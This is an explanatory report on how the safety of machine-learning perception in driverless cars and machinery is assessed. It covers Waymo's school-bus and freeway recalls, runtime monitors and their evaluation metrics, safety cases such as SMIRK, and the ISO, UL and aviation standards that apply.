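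None of these criticisms comes close to explaining an 80 percent reduction. The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets is strong, but it covers only surface streets, not freeways, in cities without appreciable snow. Waymo considers its mileage too small to compare deaths. Even if there had been no deaths, its 271.3 million miles would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

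The record also pools many software versions. The software that Waymo introduced widely in mid-September 2025 was in use for about eight weeks before a correction replaced it. At roughly two million miles a week, that is about 16 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about 3.4 serious crashes. Even zero serious crashes over that distance would barely have been enough to show that this version had a lower serious-crash rate than human drivers.

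### A low crash rate and an uncontrolled hazard

Because of a fault in that software, some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing and its stop arm was still out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed. Vehicles must wait during these signals because children may be crossing. The cars had long had a feature that moves them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, and the software began to classify the cars as blocking the bus.

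Waymo's software had already passed 100 million miles of driving in July 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). If the behaviour first appeared with the update, as the recall report says, none of those miles could have revealed it. Waymo corrected the software in all 3,067 vehicles by November 17. By then it knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

Nobody was hit in these school-bus violations, so they do not appear in the injury statistics. Twelve citations in about seven weeks is roughly 0.8 per million miles. If one violation in 1,000 injured a child, the fleet's injury rate of 0.67 per million miles would rise by less than 0.001, too little to notice in the total. But if a car met a loading school bus once every 10,000 miles, the 12 violations would be almost one in every hundred encounters. Waymo's published mileage data do not include the number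 of such encounters, so outsiders cannot calculate the true rate.

The correction may not have been enough. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a car that stopped for a bus in Austin on January 12, 2026, and prompted a remote assistant to check whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers are a poor standard here too.

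Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a query in November 2026 into whether the recall had fixed the problem, because most of the incidents the agency had identified occurred after the correction. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the correction failed. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour and has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

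In a second case, reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 9, 2026. Nobody was hurt, but California's regulator called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard" to workers in construction zones and banned it. Waymo's remedy for now is to keep its cars off freeways, which removes the hazard by narrowing the operational design domain. Waymo's crash comparison could not have revealed this hazard in advance because it excludes freeways.

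### What fleet data say about one component

Service records are good evidence for validation because they cover the whole car in real use, including situations that no one thought to specify, but they are poor evidence about a detector inside the car. A fleet that crashes in one of every million dangerous encounters might have a detector that misses one hazard in 1,000, with the rest of the system catching all but one in 1,000 of those misses. Or its detector might miss one hazard in 100,000, with the rest of the system catching only nine in ten of those misses. The crash rate is the same in both cases, but a car that used the first detector without backup could be expected to crash in one of every 1,000 dangerous encounters.

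Even when a failure is known, it may not be clear which component caused it. In the school-bus recall, the cars had recognised the bus well enough to stop for it, so a better detector would not have helped. A new prediction method and an older rule about priority vehicles led to the mistake, and in the January incident, a person in Michigan made the mistake.

Engineers can still learn about a component from fleet recordings if they look beyond crashes. For example, they can measure how long the detector took to find each stopped vehicle, using later frames taken from closer up to determine what was there. The stopped-car calculation needs this kind of data on complete approaches. If the detector misses a stopped vehicle in 53 frames and the car brakes in time on the 54th, the recording contains those 53 misses even though there is no crash to count.

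## Uncertainty estimates and runtime monitors

A car can be much safer than its detector if its other parts tolerate the detector's errors or catch them in time. A tracker can tolerate errors by continuing to track a vehicle that the detector misses for a few frames. A runtime monitor is a separate part that checks the learned component during operation and triggers a safe response, such as braking, when the output seems unreliable.

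### How a monitor changes the requirement

Let e be the component's rate of dangerous errors, and d the share of those errors that the monitor detects early enough for a safe response. The rate that remains is

residual rate = e × (1 − d)

The safety goal for the stopped vehicle allows one failure in two million encounters. A single network with a monitor may therefore fail more often than that:

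| Share of errors detected | Permitted error rate of the network |
|---|---|
| No monitor | 1 in 2,000,000 encounters |
| 90 percent | 1 in 200,000 |
| 99 percent | 1 in 20,000 |
| 99.9 percent | 1 in 2,000 |
| 99.998 percent | 1 in 40 |

If the network misses 3 percent of stopped vehicles, the monitor must detect all but at most one in 60,000 of those errors. Safety also depends on the response to an alarm. If the brakes fail to prevent the crash after one alarm in 100, at least 1 percent of the errors remain dangerous, however good the monitor is.

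False alarms limit how strict a monitor can be. At ten images per second, a monitor that wrongly rejects one image in a thousand raises 36 false alarms an hour.

### Calibrated confidence

The easiest warning sign to obtain is the network's own confidence. The National Academies committee calls an uncertainty estimate calibrated if events assigned a probability p happen with frequency p. For example, if a calibrated component gives a 99 percent probability that a pedestrian will walk to one of several places, pedestrians must go to one of those places in 99 percent of such cases.

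A planner can use uncertainty estimates without switching the component off. In the committee's example, the vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, so the car slows down and moves closer, which may make the object recognisable. If the object is of an unknown kind and looks able to move, the car gives it a wide margin.

Raw confidence values are often too high. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, that the last step of a typical classifier merely scales its outputs to add up to 1. One alternative is to run the network several times with random parts switched off, or to run several networks, and measure how much the answers vary. According to the survey, methods with provably accurate estimates are too slow for real-time use, and the approximations are either still too slow or not reliable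 enough for safety-critical systems.

Good calibration also does not guarantee that confidence scores help identify errors. A detector that is right on 97 percent of images and reports 97 percent confidence for every image is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. For a network that estimates the distance to a vehicle, it works like this:

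1. Collect n labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. Calculate the size of the network's error on each, and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose a permitted failure rate α, and take the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For each new vehicle, report the range from the estimate minus q to the estimate plus q.

The guarantee is

P(true distance lies in the range) ≥ 1 − α

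With 999 examples and α = 0.01, q is the 990th smallest error. If that error is 4 metres, an estimate of 30 metres becomes a range of 26 to 34 metres. A car that needs 26 metres to stop should then brake at once, whereas with the estimate alone it could have waited.

The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 999 old examples and the new one is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 99 percent probability of being among the 990 smallest. This argument holds regardless of how the network works or how good it is, but a poor network produces wide ranges.

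Exchangeability fails if engineers collect the examples on dry roads and the car then drives in snow. Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is an average over all vehicles. If white trailers make up less than 1 percent of them, the ranges could be wrong for every white trailer and the guarantee would still be true. Very low failure rates also require a lot of data. For α = 5 × 10⁻⁷, the position in step 3 lies beyond the end of the list unless n is about two million, and with fewer examples the only valid range is "any distance". The method also gives no range for a vehicle that the detector misses.

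### Detecting unfamiliar input

Other monitors look for inputs on which the network is likely to fail. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built three of them for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

- An operating-conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the limits of a normal approach.
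- An image monitor measures brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are), and rejects images with values that were extreme in the training data.
- A model monitor records values from inside the network for detections that were correct in training, draws boxes around groups of these values, and rejects a detection whose values fall outside all the boxes.

There are many variants of runtime monitors, but no theory for choosing between them. *Monitizer* (2024), a tool for comparing monitors, describes the field as "a search for a good heuristic".

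However, a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs can still miss wrong outputs and reject correct ones. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images for networks that classify small images. It rejected every image from outside the original dataset and accepted every image from inside it. Even when the unfamiliar images showed entirely new kinds of object, the detector missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors in most cases, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. It did worse when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of the originals, and it rejected many that the network had classified correctly. For example, when the researchers doubled the brightness, one network still classified 80 percent of the images correctly, down from 94 percent, so four out of five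 rejections would have been needless.

### Other sensors and fallback controllers

A monitor can also compare the network's output with something independent of it. Ferreira and colleagues describe systems that check the output of a camera-based network against lidar points or a second camera, and others that look for objects flickering in and out of view. They consider comparisons between sensors very powerful for geometric questions, such as whether something solid is ahead, but lidar does little to show whether a traffic light is red.

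Once the monitor raises an alarm, another component has to take over. In a simplex architecture, a complex learned controller operates the system until the system gets close to an unsafe state, and then a simple controller takes over. Engineers can often prove the simple controller safe, provided it receives correct values for quantities such as distance and speed.

Ferreira and colleagues point out that this is hard to arrange when a camera network supplies those values, because the simple controller then depends on the component that has just failed. Designers usually have the system hand control to a human driver or brake hard instead. Handing over control is dangerous if the driver has no time to react, and braking hard may be dangerous on a motorway.

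### Unknown errors and common failures

Engineers measure d on errors they have collected. Suppose a monitor detects 99 percent of these, but one in ten real errors is of a kind they have not collected, of which the monitor detects only 20 percent. The true d is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.20, or about 91 percent, and the residual rate is about nine times higher than the engineers estimated.

A runtime monitor usually calculates a score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold that engineers have chosen. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) tested ways of choosing this threshold for image classifiers, using 24 monitors and nine kinds of disturbance. Thresholds worked best when they were tuned on normal images plus examples of the same disturbance used in the test. Tuning on the other eight kinds did not make up for leaving that one out. Engineers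 who had such examples, however, would normally add them to the training data.

The National Academies committee calls the idea of collecting novel inputs paradoxical for the same reason. Engineers can hold back some known novelties and measure how many the monitor detects, but the result is valid only if these represent the novelties still to come, which the committee concludes nobody can check before deployment. It makes the same point about monitors that detect when a car has left its operational design domain, and adds that such a monitor may use a fallible network to recognise fog.

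The monitor may also fail on the same inputs as the component. Suppose 1 percent of encounters happen in dense fog, where the detector and the monitor each fail half the time, independently of each other. In all other encounters, each fails once in 1,000. Each then fails in about 0.6 percent of encounters overall, and multiplying these rates gives a joint failure rate of about one in 28,000. But both fail together in a quarter of the fog encounters, so the true rate is about one in 400. The monitor therefore detects 58 percent of the detector's errors, not the 99.4 percent expected if their failures were independent across all encounters. This fraction, d, would be zero if the two always failed on the same inputs.

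Monitors that read the network's internal values are especially prone to this problem. The committee explains that a network learns only the features its training task requires. If a new object differs from known ones only in other features, the network's internal values look normal and the monitor misses the difference.

In the runway experiment, for example, the model monitor rejected 20 percent of the ordinary test images on which the network made errors and 8 percent of the rest. Dario and colleagues then added heavy noise, which raised the network's error rate from 20 to 82 percent. The monitor then rejected only 6 percent of the images with errors but 46 percent of those without, which is worse than rejecting images at random. The image monitor rejected every noisy image, so it let no error through, but it detected only 16 percent of the errors under one kind of blur.

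### Why the usual monitor scores mislead

Researchers often rate monitors by AUROC, which here is the probability that a random error gets a higher alarm score than a random correct output. Suppose 99 of 100 errors score higher than every correct output, and the remaining error scores lower than every correct output. The AUROC is 0.99, but the monitor can detect the remaining error only by rejecting every output. If a network misses 3 percent of stopped vehicles and the monitor fails to detect one in 100 of those misses, the failure rate is still 600 times the permitted rate.

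Like average precision, AUROC includes thresholds that the car will never use. Another common score fixes the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95 percent of correct outputs. At ten images per second, rejecting the other 5 percent causes up to 1,800 false alarms an hour.

These numbers, like accuracy scores for detectors, give every error the same weight, whether or not it is dangerous. Many papers also test whether monitors detect unfamiliar images instead of errors, and this can change which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors both ways and got different rankings.

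### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for the whole system, each averaged over the situations it will meet:

safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it

residual hazard = safety with a perfect component − safety with the monitor

availability cost = mission progress without the monitor − progress with it

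Engineers have to define "safety" and "progress" for their own system. In the simplest version, every undetected error counts as one unit of hazard. If the component's error rate is e and the monitor detects a fraction d of those errors, the safety gain is e × d and the residual hazard is e × (1 − d). The two always add up to e, the hazard of the unmonitored component.

Dario and colleagues used this simple version on 2,212 runway images. The last column and row of the table are further calculations from their results.

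| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate in accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Image | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Model | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |
| Random rejection of 41% of images | 0.082 | 0.120 | 0.326 | 20.2% |

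Together, the three monitors cut the residual hazard almost in half, but they rejected 41 percent of all images. Rejecting the same share at random would have reduced the hazard nearly as much, and the images the monitors accepted were, on average, only slightly safer than the full set. However, the researchers chose simple monitors to illustrate their categories, and the operating-conditions monitor is meant to reject images from abnormal approaches even when the network gets them right. The researchers conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

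The evaluation of a runtime monitor can change greatly with the definition of safety. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that brakes for a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. In 53 runs, they disturbed the camera images with smoke, glare, noise and other faults. A monitor checked the contrast of the images and the consistency of the detections, and stopped the car if either looked wrong.

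| What counts as hazard | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any detection error | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| An accident | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Measured by detection errors, the monitor handled three-quarters of the hazard with little downside, but it prevented only about four of the eight accidents that would have happened, and the car lost 80 percent of its driving time. It lost that much mainly because a single false alarm ended the run. A real car could drive on afterwards, so 80 percent is probably too pessimistic. However, the simulated car stopped instantly, which no real car can do, so the simulation probably overstates how many accidents the monitor would prevent.

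In their third example, a drone has to choose an emergency landing site. The monitor removed 81 percent of the hazard when scored on individual sites, but about a third when scored on where the drone actually landed, because rejecting a good site may leave only worse ones.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, the fuzzy-logic study that reused the stopped-car case, included a monitor that raised alarms at random. This random monitor had a safety gain of 0.20, compared with 0.19 for a trained decision tree, at a similar availability cost. When only dangerous misses counted, the study's own monitor detected none. A neural network detected about 85 percent, but it also raised a needless alarm on 77 percent of images. Small differences in this study deserve little weight, because safety gain and residual hazard should by definition add up to the same total for every monitor,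 and here they don't.

Ferreira and colleagues cite an experiment with a taxiing aircraft in which a combination of four monitors always kept the aircraft on the runway. But they also cite a benchmark in which several published monitors did poorly despite good results in their original papers. They consider the evidence too inconsistent to draw firm conclusions about which methods work.

### Can a simple monitor contain a complex component?

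Some engineers would treat the learned component as untrustworthy and build a safe shell around it. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes such a shell for a simulated robot arm that learned by trial and error to move a workpiece near a human worker. In 10,000 simulated scenarios, each protective measure made the robot safer, and all of them together worked better than any one alone. The shell sometimes intervened when the robot would have finished safely by itself, but the institute judged the lost productivity acceptable. The paper gives no accident rates, so readers cannot compare the results with a safety goal.

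The opposing view is that a monitor needs its own perception to guard a perception component adequately. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of emergency braking. A laser can measure the distance to an obstacle but cannot reliably distinguish a pedestrian, for whom the car should stop, from a moving vehicle, for which it may only need to slow slightly. Stopping for every obstacle would make the car barely usable.

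Each view is right about different hazards. A shell suits the robot arm and the taxiing aircraft because a few measured quantities describe the danger and stopping is usually safe. It also suits the part of a car's task that needs only obstacle detection by radar or lidar. It does not suit a car's response to a school bus with flashing lights, because the danger depends on what the lights mean. In the Austin incident, a human checked the car's judgement and also got it wrong.

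A second neural network can still be a useful monitor if it fails on different inputs from the first. But showing that it does by testing alone would take as many encounters as testing the whole car, as it would for networks that vote.

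## Safety cases and standards

Proofs, tests, service records and monitors each cover part of what a camera network has to do, so engineers usually combine them in a safety case. Hawkins and colleagues define a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the car fails to stop in at most one of two million encounters with a stopped vehicle". The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. For the car with three voting networks, the smaller claims might be that each network misses at most 4 vehicles in 10,000, that the networks miss vehicles independently, and that the voting logic and brakes work. The evidence might be 7,500 encounters per network without a miss, recordings of all three sensors together, and a review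 of the voting code. Engineers also state the context (dry motorways, up to 60 km/h) and any assumptions. They often draw the safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses a different shape for each kind of element. In this example, the diagram could show that the independence claim has the weakest support.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, the procedure from the University of York, provides templates for the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. It has six stages, and engineers return to earlier ones when a later one reveals a problem:

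1. Scoping. Engineers give the component a safety requirement that does not mention machine learning or any metric. The rule that a detector must identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away is one example.
2. Requirements. They translate this into quantities they can measure on a network, such as finding people in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and locating them to within 5 pixels.
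3. Data. They specify what makes the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. They then collect three separate sets, for development, internal testing and verification.
4. Learning. Developers train several networks, record their decisions, and choose one using the internal test data.
5. Verification. People who did not develop the network test it on data that the developers have never seen, or prove properties of it. Every requirement needs at least one such check.
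6. Deployment. Engineers install the network in the system, test it in realistic scenarios, and plan a response to the errors they expect. They also monitor assumptions, such as that the car drives only in daylight.

In the second stage, engineers turn each hazard into measurable requirements for the component. Hawkins and colleagues explain that engineers cannot measure risk directly on a network, so they have to express it through measures such as the number of correct detections. To check the requirements, they suggest either having experts review them or simulating a system that meets them to see whether it is safe. Simulation is more informative, provided that its missed detections cluster as they do on the road.

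The guidance gives 0.93 only as an illustration and does not derive it from a hazard. The argument template explicitly assumes that the requirements from the first stage are correct, and the safety case for the whole system has to justify this assumption.

### SMIRK, a public safety case

Companies rarely publish safety cases. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built an emergency-braking system for a simulated car and published its code, its data and a complete AMLAS safety case for its learned component. They believe it is the first complete public safety case for such a component in a driver-assistance system.

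When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a YOLO network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a monitor checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, and a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar object. If the detection also passes a plausibility check, the car brakes at full power.

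The operational design domain is deliberately limited to single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

The team identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for one that isn't there. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK misses but cannot counteract needless emergency braking, so the limit on false positives is much stricter than the limit on misses. The table shows four of the six performance requirements and the results on the verification data.

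| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with at most one miss, within 80 m | at least 99% | 99.9% | 97.7% |

SMIRK met the other two requirements. Its largest position error was 13 centimetres (the limit was 50), and it took at most 52 milliseconds to process an image (the limit was 100).

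The 93 percent figure comes from the illustration in the AMLAS guidance, and Borg and colleagues then checked that it was feasible for SMIRK. An earlier study of monitors inspired the limits of 7 percent and 0.1 percent. The team adapted the sequence rule and the 50-centimetre limit from the crossing study by Gauerhof and colleagues. None of the limits is derived from a tolerable collision rate, because the requirement on the whole system doesn't specify one. It requires the system to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

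Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements. However, the table shows that it fails at least one of the four limits as written, both with and without the monitor. Without the monitor, there are too many false positives, although about half of them are loosely fitting boxes around real children. With the monitor, too many sequences contain repeated misses. The published test tables use a limit of 97 percent for these sequences instead of the required 99 percent, and SMIRK meets only the looser limit.

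The results for subgroups reveal a further problem. These percentages are calculated from the published counts and cover all distances.

| Pedestrians in the verification data | Missed by detector alone | Missed with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Male construction worker | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Child | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Anyone partly outside the picture | 16% | 22% |

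Most of the children SMIRK missed were more than 80 metres away, where the requirements do not apply. It missed 0.6 percent of the children within 80 metres.

The misses of the construction worker are more worrying. The monitor caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 were of this figure. The team had trained the monitor on three other figures, so the construction worker's clothes probably differed too much from the training data. SMIRK also keeps rejecting an object once the monitor has rejected it, so one mistake can prevent the car from braking for the rest of the approach. The monitor rejected every cone, cube and other basic shape, as intended, but it also made SMIRK miss a person whom a car could easily meet on a country road.

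The team also tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, chosen to cover all pairs of conditions. SMIRK braked as soon as it could in all 25, including four with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 to 20 metres ahead, and in one of these the car barely slowed before impact. Another 25 runs with small random changes also passed. Even if these 50 runs were a random sample of real encounters, the 3/n bound would show only that SMIRK fails to brake in less than about 6 percent of such encounters.

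Borg and colleagues claim safety only within this small domain and warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. They acknowledge that the simulated scenes vary little, that every pedestrian has the same radar signature, and that another simulator could give different results. They also found that companies were very reluctant to be named on anything that might imply liability. To go ahead, the project had to remove most of the information about which partner had done what. This reluctance may help explain why so few safety cases are public.

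### What the car and industrial standards require

None of the main standards sets a numerical limit on a neural network's errors. They differ in which other numbers they contain and in what developers must justify.

ISO 26262 has numerical targets for hardware. At level D, for example, at least 99 percent of the relevant hardware faults must be harmless or covered by a safety mechanism. For software, the standard instead recommends methods such as code reviews, coverage measurements, and coding rules against recursion and careless use of pointers. These methods suit a program whose behaviour is written in its code, but a neural network's code could follow every rule even if its parameters were random numbers and it could not recognise anything.

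Under ISO 21448, the standard on insufficient performance, developers list known dangerous situations and verify that the car handles them. They then search for unknown dangerous situations and estimate how likely the car is to encounter one. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the design or restrict its use. The standard includes examples of how to calculate an acceptance criterion, but developers have to choose and justify their own.

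ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both standards to AI in road vehicles. Developers must derive safety requirements for the AI system, manage its data, test it, and present an assurance argument. They also choose the metrics and thresholds. It is a "publicly available specification", a provisional document that ISO must convert into a full standard or withdraw within six years.

UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, requires a safety case but sets no acceptable level of risk. Its most useful idea for metrics is the safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold that developers tie to a particular claim. Suppose a safety case claims that a car illegally passes fewer than one in 100,000 loading school buses. The company must then count these events in service, and if the rate exceeds the threshold, the claim is false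 even if nobody has been hurt. Such an indicator could have revealed Waymo's school-bus hazard, which the injury statistics could not.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) is a technical report on AI in safety functions across industries, so it offers guidance rather than requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can contain requirements. TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class, the second needs additional methods, and no known set of methods is sufficient for the third. TR 5469 sets no limit on a network's errors, but the older industrial standard IEC 61508 sets limits for a whole safety function. At SIL 4, for example, a function in continuous operation must have fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour.

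It is reasonable to let developers set the limit on the network's miss rate, because the acceptable rate depends heavily on the rest of the car and on how misses cluster. A single limit for all cars would be far too strict for some and far too loose for others. But compliance with a standard then does not show how much risk a company has accepted, so an assessor needs to examine both how the company derived its limit and whether the network meets it.

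### Aviation

For large aircraft, a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", which in practice means a probability of less than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Aircraft software is assigned a development assurance level instead of a failure rate. The levels range from A, where an error could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set out its expectations for machine learning in a concept paper. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the concept paper extends the V-model to a W-shaped process, adding phases for training a network and verifying what it has learned. Applicants must show that the network is stable and robust throughout its operational design domain, including in unusual cases, and provide a quantified bound on how well it generalises to new inputs.

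A simple version of such a bound, for a finished network tested on n independent images, is

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

where δ is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong. With a million images and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 0.0012. A network with no errors in the test could therefore still be wrong on about one image in 800. The 3/n bound, which is tighter when there are no errors, gives three in a million. Both are bounds per image, not per flight hour. EASA's concept paper leaves the value of the bound to the applicant.

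These documents were not yet a finished set of binding rules in 2026. EASA published its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. In August 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* still took its requirements from the concept paper. It also called the joint industry standard, SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324, "forthcoming" and referred to it by an earlier number, AS6983.

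Researchers have shown that some learned components, such as one that reads runway signs, can fit conventional aviation processes up to level C, where a failure would be serious but not catastrophic. Higher levels need methods designed for AI. The correction tables for collision-avoidance networks fit unusually well because the criterion is agreement with the original table at every point, which an assessor can check exactly.

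### The first certifications

In December 2026, the German testing company TÜV SÜD certified a driverless tractor from the British company Oxa that moves trailers around ports and logistics yards. TÜV SÜD describes the tractor as the first machinery it has certified in which AI performs safety functions (Browning, 2026, *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety*).

TÜV SÜD assessed the tractor under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces the Machinery Directive. The regulation becomes fully mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to TÜV SÜD's *Preparing for the EU Machinery Regulation* (2025). Oxa's chief executive Paul Newman told Browning that from then on, manufacturers can no longer certify machinery themselves if it relies on machine learning for safety, and need an independent "notified body". TÜV SÜD lists three routes, in which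 the notified body examines a type of machine, the manufacturer's full quality system, or a single unit.

The assessment of Oxa's tractor covered perception, collision avoidance and cybersecurity. Business Quarter's *British autonomous technology secures EU certification* (2026) adds that Oxa takes responsibility as manufacturer for the complete vehicle, not just its software. Companies that use the tractor still have to assess the risks at their own sites. Neither report gives a miss rate, a false-alarm rate, a limit for either, or the number of hours tested. The reports therefore show that an independent body accepted the evidence, but not how safe the tractor is.

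Several other driverless tractors had passed assessments earlier. Tech.eu's *FERNRIDE becomes first in Europe to earn TÜV SÜD certification* (2025) reports that Fernride's safety concept and system design were certified under the old directive. TÜV SÜD (2025) describes the same work more modestly, as an assessment of the safety and cybersecurity concept that prepares for further steps towards conformity. *Outrider safety system for self-driving terminal tractors passes TÜV SÜD assessment* (Osborne, 2025) reports the American company's announcement that its system had passed under a separate TÜV SÜD framework, with 14 mechanisms to respond to more than 200,000 hazards. EVmagz reports that the Swiss company Embotech received a certificate covering functional safety, electrical safety, electromagnetic compatibility and cybersecurity.

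If TÜV SÜD's description of Oxa's tractor is right, the safety functions TÜV SÜD certified in earlier machines did not depend on AI. That would be a sensible design for a fenced yard, where stopping for any obstacle is usually acceptable. It would also mean that the earlier certificates are little precedent for judging a learned component.

### Do safety cases hide weak evidence?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and give too little weight to contrary evidence. She would rather have engineers try to show that a system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis.

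The standard example of a failed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise. An independent adviser also failed to catch the safety case's errors.

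In a large safety argument, small doubts about individual claims can also add up to a substantial overall doubt that is easy to overlook. If a safety case depends on 20 claims and engineers are 98 percent confident in each, the probability that at least one is false could be as high as 40 percent.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have proposed a stricter method for building safety cases, called Assurance 2.0. As far as possible, each step in the argument should be deductive, so that the main claim must be true if all its supporting claims are true. Evidence is used only to support the lowest-level claims. For example, "the network passed its tests, so it finds pedestrians throughout its domain" is not deductive. Engineers have to add a claim that the test images represent the whole domain, and then find evidence for it. Reviewers may still doubt that claim, but they can see that the argument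 depends on it.

Their method also makes engineers record possible counter-arguments, called defeaters, and answer them. This responds directly to Leveson's objection, although a team can still record only the counter-arguments it knows how to answer. Independent reviewers can add others, but the Nimrod case shows that appointing a reviewer is not enough.

In SMIRK's safety case, the sequence limit changed from 99 percent in the requirement to 97 percent in the test, even though a separate company led the verification, the team formally inspected its requirements, and the paper was peer reviewed. A defeater such as "the monitor may reject people in unfamiliar clothing" would have directed attention to the construction worker. Outsiders can find both problems because Borg and colleagues published their requirements and the counts behind their percentages. The two press reports on Oxa's tractor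 contain no figures that would allow a similar check.
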